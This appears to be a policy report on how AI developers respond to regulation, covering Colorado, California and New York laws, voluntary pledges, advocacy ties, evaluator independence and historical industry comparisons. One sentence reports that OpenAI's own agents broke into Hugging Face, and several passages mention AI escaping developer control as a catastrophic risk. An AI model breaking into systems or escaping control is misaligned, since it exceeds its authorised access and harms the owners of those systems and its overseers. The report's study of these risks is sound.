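Colorado's AI Act would have required companies that develop or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". xAI sued in April 2026 to block the law before its start date of 30 June, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The federal government joined the case two weeks later. It had never before intervened in a case against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

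The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In its view, Colorado was forcing companies to correct for unintended differences between racial or other groups, while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Supporters of the law could answer that an employer's software can unfairly reject qualified applicants even if nobody intended it to.

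A federal court paused enforcement of Colorado's 2024 Act. In May, the state passed a weaker law that dropped mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moved the start date to January 2027 (AI Law Wiki, 2026). The lawsuit probably hastened the rewrite, but it wasn't the only cause. The governor had expressed doubts when he signed the original Act, and legislators had already postponed it once.

xAI's record is more consistent than it first appears. It accepted the EU's chapter on catastrophic risks but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. In December 2025 it had also sued California over a separate law that requires developers to describe their training data. The company seems to tolerate rules about disasters and to fight rules about what goes into its models or how they treat different groups of people. Anyone who judged it by Colorado alone would expect it to sue over SB 53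 too.

### Laws about to take effect

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. WXXI News (2026) reported that developers had to start registering with the state in November 2026. As amended, the Act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

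A company that has prepared for California's rules can reuse much of its paperwork in New York, which should make compliance there cheaper. But Illinois also passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026, and each additional state makes companies more interested in a single federal law that caps what states can require.

### Promises without penalties

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models internally and externally before release, protect them from theft, report publicly on their limits and develop ways to label AI-generated content. More companies joined later.

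*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 of these companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting their models from theft, where 11 of them got zero. These scores may understate what companies did, since publishing security details can help thieves. They still show that a company could sign the commitments without giving the public any way to check whether it had kept them.

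Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its own Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, was to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that pausing would do little good if less careful companies carried on.

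That argument is reasonable, and it is also the best argument for a law, since a law can stop every company at once. But competition was predictable in 2023, and the original promise was valuable mainly because it seemed to bind Anthropic even when keeping it would hurt its business. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from changing the pledge, because the pledge was in its voluntary policy, not in the framework it had published for California.

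Anthropic can still slow down, as it did when it delayed a new model in late 2026. But it now decides case by case, so outsiders can no longer point to a condition that requires it to stop.

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on advanced AI. They agreed to set up internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for the risks. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The FRONTIER Act would legally require outside audits.

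In survey experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, industry-wide promises reduced support for binding rules the most. Some of the accord's signatories may have wanted that result, but that motive fits OpenAI and Anthropic poorly, since both kept calling for mandatory rules afterwards. Google and Meta had opposed several state bills, and the accord let them endorse audits without accepting a legal duty to have them.

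### Compliance, narrowing, litigation and reversal

The table sorts these episodes by what the companies did. Compliance means doing what a rule or pledge requires, and narrowing means reducing what it requires through amendment or interpretation. Litigation means asking a court to block the rule, and reversal means withdrawing a commitment.

| Episode | Classification | Evidence that would change it |
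|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sign the full EU code | Compliance, so far mostly on paper | A Commission finding that a company broke its duties |
| xAI signs one chapter | Compliance on safety, unproven on the rest | A public account of how it meets the other duties |
| Meta refuses the code | Narrowing | Proof that it meets the Act in full by other means |
| European companies seek a two-year pause | Narrowing | A campaign to repeal the duties, which would be opposition |
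| OpenAI explains its framework after the Midas Project's complaint | Narrowing, if the group read the framework correctly | Earlier documents showing that OpenAI always read it this way |
| xAI sues Colorado | Litigation, followed by a weaker law | None, since the case is a matter of record |
| Companies carry out the 2023 White House commitments | Partial compliance | Access to security measures they kept private |
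| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Reversal | A new pledge with equally firm conditions |
| Six companies sign the 2026 accord | Too early to classify | The first outside audits |

No frontier developer is known to have openly defied a safety duty already in force. The clearest reversal was of a pledge, and the clearest lawsuit was over a law that had not yet taken effect. The lack of open defiance is mildly encouraging, but the duties in force have been light. They mostly require companies to write documents, answer questions and publish some of their existing practices. No regulator has yet ordered a frontier developer to withdraw a model or postpone a launch under these laws.

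### How little a year or two proves

A company that plans to seek repeal later has almost as much reason to comply now as one that has accepted the law, because both want to avoid fines and bad publicity. Suppose half of all companies will eventually seek repeal, and 95 per cent of these comply in the first year, compared with 99 per cent of the others. An observer who sees a company comply for that year should raise their estimate of the chance that it has accepted the law from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent.

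The car makers also seemed to accept federal safety law in its first year, long before they sought a repeal in 1981. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the Commission gained the power to fine model providers four months ago.

The companies have also not yet faced a serious proposal to repeal the rules that apply to them. The Omnibus came closest in Europe, but it did not change the duties for general-purpose models, so no developer had to choose between defending those duties and letting them go. In the United States, Congress debated its moratorium on state laws before SB 53 became law. A new federal bill that cancelled California's rules without replacing them would be a much better test of whether companies would defend them, especially the companies that now praise them.

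## AI developers and the advocates who press them

Advocacy groups helped write SB 53, the California law that frontier developers now comply with. OpenAI subpoenaed one of the law's sponsors, the non-profit Encode, while the bill was still before the legislature. Other groups that campaign for AI safety laws run joint projects with developers, take money from them or their investors, or employ their former staff.

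### The groups and their ties

Some advocacy groups worry mainly about catastrophes, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. They include the Future of Life Institute, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Consumer and civil liberties groups, such as Common Sense Media and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), concentrate on harms that people already suffer. The division isn't strict. Encode, for example, also campaigns over chatbots for children.

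The advocacy groups concerned with catastrophe have the closest financial ties to AI developers. Their largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board and later joined Anthropic, where his wife is president. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first big funding round.

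If investors in Anthropic fund the grants, groups that depend on those grants have some reason to want the company to do well. But these ties don't mean that Anthropic controls the groups. Tallinn's institute has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which goes well beyond anything Anthropic has proposed.

People also move between developers, evaluators and government. Paul Christiano led a safety team at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which the evaluator METR grew, and then worked on AI safety for the US government. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's governance, suggests that the appointment was a public relations move. Christiano probably understands the risks better than most directors, but by the review's count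 he is one of only two of the foundation's 11 directors who don't also sit on the company's board.

Staff who leave a developer can be its best-informed critics, if they are free to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

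### Evaluators who need access

Evaluators depend on developers more than most advocates do, because they can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. They also need enough time and often a version without the usual safeguards. SB 53 doesn't require developers to provide any of this. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may lose access to the next model, so it may soften the report without being asked. METR has refused payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free access and computing credits. Refusing payment makes METR more independent, but it could still lose access.

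Developers can also influence evaluators through funding. In late 2024, the research institute Epoch AI released a hard mathematics test called FrontierMath. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems until OpenAI announced a record score on it that December. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) compares evaluators to credit rating agencies, which depended on fees from the banks whose bonds they rated and so had a reason to rate those bonds generously. The paper also points out that the UK's AI Security Institute, citing security and intellectual property, often did not publish its results or reveal whether companies had acted on them. Security is a good reason to keep an unfixed flaw secret, but outsiders then can't tell whether the testing made a model any safer.

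The FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory for large developers. The developers would still pay for the audits, so auditors would face the same conflict of interest as rating agencies paid by the companies they rate.

### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues interviewed current and former congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation about industry influence on American policy. The interviews took place online and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Four were with experts at European or British organisations. The lead author asked what regulation should achieve and what companies wanted, then showed the interviewees a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Two other members of the team classified the answers independently.

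| Channel | Interviews naming it, of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer officials towards certain problems and remedies |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials at private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Companies fund research and supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models and publicise favourable examples |
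| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts or want to be close to famous executives |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Companies sponsor articles and host events with news organisations |

Companies can set the agenda without saying anything false. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than their critics. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Other interviewees worried that voluntary pledges, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would shape how officials later thought about law.

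The counts measure how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how well it worked. Interviewees chose from a list, so some may have named channels they would not have thought of themselves. None of them worked for a developer, so nobody was there to defend the industry's conduct. The study is also old for such a fast-moving subject. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important, though one of them cited a 2023 promise by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to support candidates who shared its views. The firm has since become a major donor to Leading the Future.

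Wei and colleagues' main remedy is to give governments and advocacy groups more technical expertise of their own, so they depend less on companies for information. They suggest independent funding for academics and auditors, access for civil society before officials draft a bill, and stricter limits on officials who leave for industry jobs. But a government that bars people from returning to industry may find it harder to hire anyone who understands AI. Most of the experts doubted that disclosing meetings and gifts would be enough, and many thought little could be done about officials' deference to people with high status.

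The proposals mostly address influence over government. They also help advocates, because a group with its own engineers and a secure budget can do without a company's goodwill.

### Safety research as an argument against law

Yew and Judge argue that companies can use safety research itself to resist regulation. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that technology can reduce a law's burden on a company. For example, a company might encrypt data and then claim that privacy law no longer covers the data. It can also use technology to influence future laws.

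According to Yew and Judge, developers make two claims about evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. The first is that the tests are rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous, which makes a voluntary promise to add safeguards at that point look sufficient. The second is that the science of testing is too new to support detailed laws. Yew and Judge quote Dario Amodei, who wrote about SB 1047 that the newness of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research seems to be the answer to both claims, and companies pay for some of it, which makes their voluntary frameworks look more credible.

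Yew and Judge extend the argument to alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, one model checks another's answers against written principles. According to Yew and Judge, documents from the European Parliament's archive unit described the method as ensuring that the AI follows the rules. An official who believes this description may see less need for a person to check the answers.

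The best reply is that legislators can't require a company to pass a test that doesn't exist. Without research on evaluations, the FRONTIER Act's auditors would have little to audit. A technical objection can also be self-interested and correct, as when Ford warned that airbags could hurt children who sat too close. Amodei's conduct only partly fits Yew and Judge's argument, because he eventually cautiously supported SB 1047.

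Yew and Judge accept that the techniques may protect people. Their claim is about how companies use them, and they don't show that any legislator dropped a rule as a result, though survey experiments by Malhotra and colleagues on voluntary programmes make such an effect plausible. The reply is also weaker when an evaluator keeps its results secret, because research that nobody outside the company can see is of little use for writing a law.

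### Common Sense Media and OpenAI

Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, had worked with OpenAI since early 2024 on guidance for families, but in 2025 it co-sponsored a California bill to restrict companion chatbots for children. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reported that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed that October. Common Sense Media promised in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* to strengthen the bill and try again.

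It also proposed a ballot measure. In December OpenAI proposed a rival measure that mostly repeated existing California law, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026). If voters approved both, the one with more votes would prevail. Critics accused OpenAI of trying to block stronger protections.

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The act would require companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and submit to independent safety audits (Common Sense Media, 2026). It would also ban advertising aimed at children and require companies to prevent chatbots from making children emotionally dependent. The state's attorney general would enforce it. OpenAI committed at least $10 million to the campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal report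 cited in The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*.

CalMatters reported that Common Sense Media dropped its demands to bar minors from chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation and to ban pupils' smartphones in schools. In March EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure. The coalition objected that the measure limited families' ability to sue. At least seven families were then suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations they linked to ChatGPT. Decrypt counted more than two dozen organisations behind the letter, including Encode. Another critic told LAist that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure, which would make it hard to respond to new dangers.

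Legislation then overtook the ballot measure. On 10 September Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. This appears to be the law known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after conversations with ChatGPT. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Adam's Law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including content about self-harm, romantic roleplay, and manipulation that isolates users from family and friends. OpenAI negotiated over the bill and then supported it. Anthropic, which doesn't allow users under 18, negotiated an exemption.

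Common Sense Media fits the test for co-optation in that its demands shrank after it joined forces with OpenAI, while EPIC and its allies kept theirs. But OpenAI also made concessions, abandoning a measure that would have changed very little and accepting audits and limits on advertising. Common Sense Media had reason to fear that two competing measures would confuse voters and that OpenAI could outspend it. The episode therefore looks more like a compromise made under pressure than co-optation.

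The final law suggests that advocates could get better terms than the compromise. The law included liability, which the coalition's objections had helped to keep under discussion, and the legislature can amend it like any other law. Common Sense Media's measure may still have helped by giving legislators a reason to act before voters did.

### Public First and the employees' letter

Anthropic's gifts to Public First were unusual because a regulated company was paying a group to elect people who would regulate it. Public First did not reduce its demands afterwards. Anthropic announced its first gift in February 2026, and in June Brad Carson, a co-founder of the group, attacked the federal draft that would have limited state AI laws. Public First also supported Scott Wiener, whose bill SB 1047 Anthropic had backed only cautiously.

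This isn't strong evidence of independence, because Public First was only a few months old when Anthropic began funding it and had made few demands before then to compare with its later ones. Anthropic's money equals nearly two-thirds of what the group says it spent on the midterms. The group would face a harder choice if a promising candidate wanted a rule that Anthropic opposed. Even if the money never changes a decision, it lets opponents describe the campaign for AI safety law as one company's attack on its rivals.

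The third episode began inside the companies, when AI employees issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signatories already depended on developers for their salaries, so comparing their demands before and after the tie doesn't work here. Still, employees have contradicted their employers before. In 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies publicly supported SB 1047 while OpenAI, Google and Meta were resisting it.

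By the end of November, after endorsing the letter, both companies were making broader requests of their own than they had in September. These requests are an imperfect guide to what the employees wanted, though, because executives who adopt a cause can choose which parts of it to press in Congress. For example, the three export bills that both companies supported would bind chip suppliers, not AI developers.

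Employees also have influence that outside advocates lack, since a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. The Brockmans dropped their second gift to Leading the Future after OpenAI's staff objected. An employee risks little by signing a letter that the company endorses, but could risk more by objecting to how its president spends his money.

### Subpoenas, complaints and refusals

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits critical of it, including Encode and The Midas Project, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk over its plan to become a more conventional company. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home demanding his private messages about SB 53.

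Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's case in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. That was a fair question in a lawsuit against a very rich competitor. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode. The demand for messages about SB 53 is harder to defend, because the bill had little to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. Joshua Achiam, who led work on the company's mission, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said that doing so might put his career at risk.

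A smaller dispute followed in 2026, when Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no campaigning experience, proposed two ballot measures to create state bodies that would oversee AI companies. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI looked into his background, found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, and asked California's campaign finance watchdog to investigate. Oldham said he barely knew her work and had written the measures himself with help from chatbots. Anthropic also opposed the measures. Oldham withdrew them, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI".

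OpenAI could reasonably suspect a hidden sponsor, since ballot campaigns in California usually cost millions of dollars. But a complaint from a company of its size frightens someone without a legal team, whether or not the company intends it to. Both disputes show that OpenAI did not rely on winning its critics over. The popular three-step claim, in which an industry draws moderate advocates to its side, does not account for a company that works with one children's group while demanding documents from another non-profit.

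Other groups have grown without partnering with developers. PauseAI, founded in 2023, protests outside AI companies' offices and wants an international halt to training the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence gathered more than 100,000 signatures.

### What closeness wins and what it limits

Advocates who work with developers can point to rules that began with insiders. METR's founders helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, and Anthropic published the first one in 2023. Two years later, SB 53 required every large frontier developer to publish a similar framework. In 2024, current and former employees asked for a right to warn the public about dangers, and SB 53 later gave whistleblowers some protection. People who had never worked with a frontier model would have found it harder to design either rule.

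Critics reply that one would expect these rules from people who know what companies will accept. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want a law that copies their existing practice, since it requires little of them and binds their competitors. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) described how SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after technology industry lobbying. The AI Now Institute made a similar complaint about federal policy, saying that officials had come to follow the industry's expertise. As evidence, it cited the 2024 agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI let the government test their models.

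The two California laws seem to support the critics, but the differences between them may have other causes. Adam's Law, a chatbot law that groups outside the AI safety movement did much to shape, makes companies liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. SB 53, on which people close to the developers had more influence, mostly requires companies to publish their plans and report incidents. But legislators faced grieving parents and active lawsuits when they wrote Adam's Law, whereas SB 53 concerned disasters that had not happened. Newsom had also vetoed a stricter safety bill the year before, and advocates with no ties to developers would have needed his signature too.

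A good relationship with OpenAI did not guarantee advocates a good bargain elsewhere. In *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, McQue (2026) found technology companies trying to write state chatbot rules that would exempt some of their main products. Events may also change a company's position more than friendly advocates can. In August 2026, after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had resisted a year earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

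## Whether AI developers differ from earlier industries

OpenAI resisted SB 53 in 2025 and asked California to strengthen it a year later. People who follow AI companies closely would explain such a reversal differently. Some see the usual industry shift from opposition to support, only faster, and others see an attempt to shut out rivals. Others expect companies to oppose regulation again as long as they can cite competition with China, and still others think some companies were worried about AI's risks all along.

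### The old sequence, only faster

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicted that AI would follow the same "common reform cycle" as cars, television and the internet. People promote a technology's benefits, problems accumulate, the public demands intervention, and politicians respond with rules. The prediction was bold in May 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but it looks more plausible now. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

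The cycle describes the public and politicians. To study companies, researchers at four universities analysed 100 news articles about four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. According to TUN's *Study*, they found 27 patterns of corporate influence and compared them to the tactics of tobacco, drug and oil companies. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, the research group's own summary, identifies the two most common kinds as portraying regulation as red tape that stifles innovation and breaking or stretching existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

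AI developers do resemble earlier industries, but the resemblance is better evidence of shared tactics than of a shared progression from opposition to acceptance. Any company facing a costly rule has reason to call it red tape, even if it will never accept the rule. News articles also favour conflict, and these were published before OpenAI called for mandatory federal rules. Margarida Silva of SOMO, a Dutch non-profit, agrees in TechCentral.ie that AI companies use the oil and tobacco industries' tactics, but stresses that they are much wealthier. Their wealth could make their opposition last longer.

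OpenAI moved faster than car makers did. It opposed SB 1047, a California bill, in August 2024 and asked for mandatory federal rules about two years later, in September 2026, whereas car makers opposed any federal safety law for about eight years. But OpenAI had proposed licences before it opposed any California bill.

Anthropic contradicts the sequence seen in earlier industries because it supported a binding rule, SB 53, from the start. It also argued against the federal moratorium on state laws. Google and Meta fit the sequence better, since both resisted state bills and neither has publicly endorsed a federal safety law.

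### A moat around the leading firms

On 15 September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, accused AI companies of asking for barriers to entry. "That sure sounds like moat digging," he said, according to NDTV Profit. A moat is a business advantage that keeps competitors out. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss slowing down together.

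Ferguson objected most to combining new rules with an antitrust exemption. Rules can raise the cost of entering a market, and an exemption can let the companies already there agree to compete less. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, similarly argued that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies could already discuss safety without a waiver, and some antitrust experts agreed.

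The main reply is that the proposed rules would reach only the largest companies. That autumn, Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill based on a framework it had published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework covers a developer only if it builds very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company just above the revenue threshold would pay 4 per cent of its AI revenue. A start-up below both thresholds would pay nothing, which would give it a small advantage over Anthropic.

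Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a regulatory threshold based on a model's characteristics will cover many more models as the technology advances, including those of smaller companies that can't afford to comply. He would regulate the company instead of the model. A revenue threshold largely avoids the problem, because a company with enough revenue to meet it can usually pay for an audit.

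Defenders also say the rules spare open models, which anyone can download and modify. Lehane asked Congress not to turn safety law into a way of restricting them. A size threshold spares most open models, but only because the models or their developers are small. If a company as large as Meta released an open model above the threshold, it could face duties it can't perform. Ball notes that developers of open models often can't monitor how people use them, and that anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. A duty to monitor use or withdraw a dangerous model could therefore end open release of the most capable models, even if it didn't mention open release. The charge that companies support regulation to keep out competitors is most plausible here, although there are also safety reasons to worry about a model nobody can withdraw.

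The leading companies may not need regulation to keep competitors out. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training a model is expensive but serving one more customer costs little, so the average cost falls as a company grows. Scarce chips, data and skilled staff also keep competitors out. But a month before his remark about moats, Ferguson had called competition between developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, legal barriers to competitors would become more valuable to the leading companies as the economic barriers shrink.

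Anthropic proposed exempting smaller developers, and OpenAI asked Congress to leave them alone. A company that wanted regulation to burden smaller rivals should oppose such exemptions, so the available evidence counts against that motive. Either company could still hope that regulation would give it an advantage over rivals of its own size.

Anthropic's draft bill invites a different criticism because several of its clauses would protect a developer from regulators more than from competitors. The government could block a model only if the model threatened, in the near future, to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause over $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. The bill would also override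 some state laws. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive.

### Rivalry with China

American developers can tell Congress that a rule binding only them will help China. The argument has some merit, because if a less careful foreign developer builds a dangerous system first, an American safety rule may have delayed the safer companies without preventing the danger. OpenAI and Google appealed to international competition in their 2025 submissions on the AI Action Plan, and OpenAI described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030". President Trump went further and called talk of AI's risk to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

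Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it persists because it suits companies and politicians. Earlier industries also cited foreign competition when they opposed regulation. DuPont feared that an American limit on CFCs would benefit European producers, but the Montreal Protocol bound both. An American safety standard also applies to Japanese cars sold in the United States. Congress can similarly regulate Chinese models sold to Americans, but it can't control what a Chinese laboratory builds for use in China. The argument about foreign competition could therefore last as long as the rivalry with China.

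One of Abiri's three objections is that a lead in AI doesn't last, since the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. But a narrow lead is also easier to lose through a short delay. Another is that good regulation often helps innovation, and he claims that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". Regulation did help Tesla, which sold emission credits to its competitors, but a company that sells safer AI has no equivalent income yet.

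His last objection, that deregulation can weaken national security directly, is the most convincing. A model without safeguards may help a foreign government or a terrorist group attack the country that built it. Anyone who wants to win the race for the sake of security has to weigh that danger too.

OpenAI cited rivalry with China in a submission resisting regulation, but eighteen months later, while the rivalry continued, it asked for mandatory rules. The White House has held to the argument for longer. OpenAI's change of position suggests that the rivalry does not give companies a permanent reason to resist regulation.

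Rivalry can also produce binding rules. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push in November 2026 to put chip export restrictions into the annual defence bill, after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's affair with a suspected Chinese spy. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Nvidia would lose customers under such a ban, but American developers would face less Chinese competition, so their support for it is weak evidence of whether they would accept safety duties of their own.

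### Companies that gave the warning

Tobacco companies publicly denied for decades that nicotine was addictive. By contrast, Sam Altman wrote in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and that governments should regulate it. The European Commission proposed its AI Act six years later, in 2021. In Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had called for regulation for several years.

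Political roles have also partly reversed. In the 1960s Congress pressed reluctant car makers, whereas PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes company leaders whose warnings ran into "political intransigence in Washington". Anthropic and OpenAI have also paused some testing and releases without a law requiring it. Grande's *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that their leaders cited these decisions when they renewed their requests for stricter rules in November.

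Kayser-Bril (2026) agrees in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies behave differently from tobacco companies, but doesn't credit them for it. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that this draws attention away from present dangers such as military uses of AI.

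Some people keep warning about AI's dangers after leaving the companies, so strategy alone doesn't explain the warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and still fears a catastrophe, but he too thinks OpenAI's talk of safety redirects the political will to act. An executive can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still prefer to manage the danger without outside inspection.

A company also risks little by asking for a law that the president opposes and can veto. An AI company's request may then be only a talking point, which is how an Exxon lobbyist described his company's support for a carbon tax.

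OpenAI warned early about the dangers of AI, then fought SB 1047, the first serious bill to address them. This counts against the view that developers who warn early about a danger are more willing to accept regulation of it. Anthropic's record is more mixed. AI Now Institute accuses it of opposing the bill before making a hedged statement of support, but it did eventually support the bill. Early warning therefore seems to have made a difference at Anthropic, but not much at OpenAI until 2026.

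### The four industries compared

In the table, each delay begins with a public warning that reached national politicians or the industry's leaders. Other starting dates are reasonable. For example, a presidential conference had already asked for safer cars in 1936, and counting from then would make the car makers' delay thirty years.

| | Cars | Tobacco | Ozone | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Years from public alarm to federal statute** | 11 (1955 to 1966) | 12 to warning labels (1953 to 1965), 56 to regulation of the product (2009) | 3 to a power to regulate (1974 to 1977), 16 to a phase-out law (1990) | No federal safety statute after more than 3 (since 2023) |
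| **Number of firms** | Three large American makers | A few, one of which came to hold about half the market | A handful worldwide | About five leading American developers, with others close behind |
| **Known technical fix when the law passed** | Yes: belts, padding and better door latches | No safe cigarette | Partly in 1977, mostly by 1990 | No agreed way to show that a model is safe |
| **Visibility of victims** | High: 53,000 road deaths in 1966 | High in total, but illness came decades after the first cigarette | Low: a higher risk of skin cancer for everyone | Low for catastrophes, higher for teenagers harmed by chatbots |
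| **Whether compliance costs differ between rivals** | Somewhat: airbags were harder to fit in small cars | Yes: limits on advertising and new products favoured Marlboro | Yes: DuPont expected to lead in substitutes | Probably: open models are harder to monitor and withdraw |

In Vormedal and Meckling's theory, unequal costs can split an industry, because companies that comply cheaply may gain from a rule. AI developers already differ in their costs and positions, so they are unlikely to form a united front as car makers did in 1960.

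A few companies can organise against a law more easily than hundreds can, but one defection also weakens their opposition more. DuPont's change of position on CFC regulation in 1986 mattered because the company made so much of the world's supply. A leading AI developer has similar power to undermine its competitors' claim that a rule is impossible to comply with.

Visible victims matter because they keep the public interested. Concern about the ozone layer, for example, faded around 1980 and returned with the discovery of the Antarctic hole. AI catastrophes have no victims yet, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Some of that concern comes from harms that frontier safety laws don't address, such as the effect of data centres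 on electricity bills, so Congress could satisfy many worried voters without regulating dangerous models.

Four industries are too few to establish which condition matters most. AI development resembles the industry that made ozone-depleting chemicals in having few firms and unequal costs, but like the tobacco industry, it has no technical fix for the harms being regulated.

### The missing technical fix

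Congress could demand safer cars in 1966 because manufacturers already had seat belts and other safety parts they could install. Officials could also check a car's safety by crashing it at a set speed and measuring the effects on a dummy.

The chemists working on CFCs had less of a solution ready, and patents on substitutes rose sharply only after the 1987 treaty. So a mandate can help create a fix that doesn't yet exist. However, the chemists knew they needed a gas that would cool a refrigerator without destroying ozone, and they could measure both properties in a laboratory.

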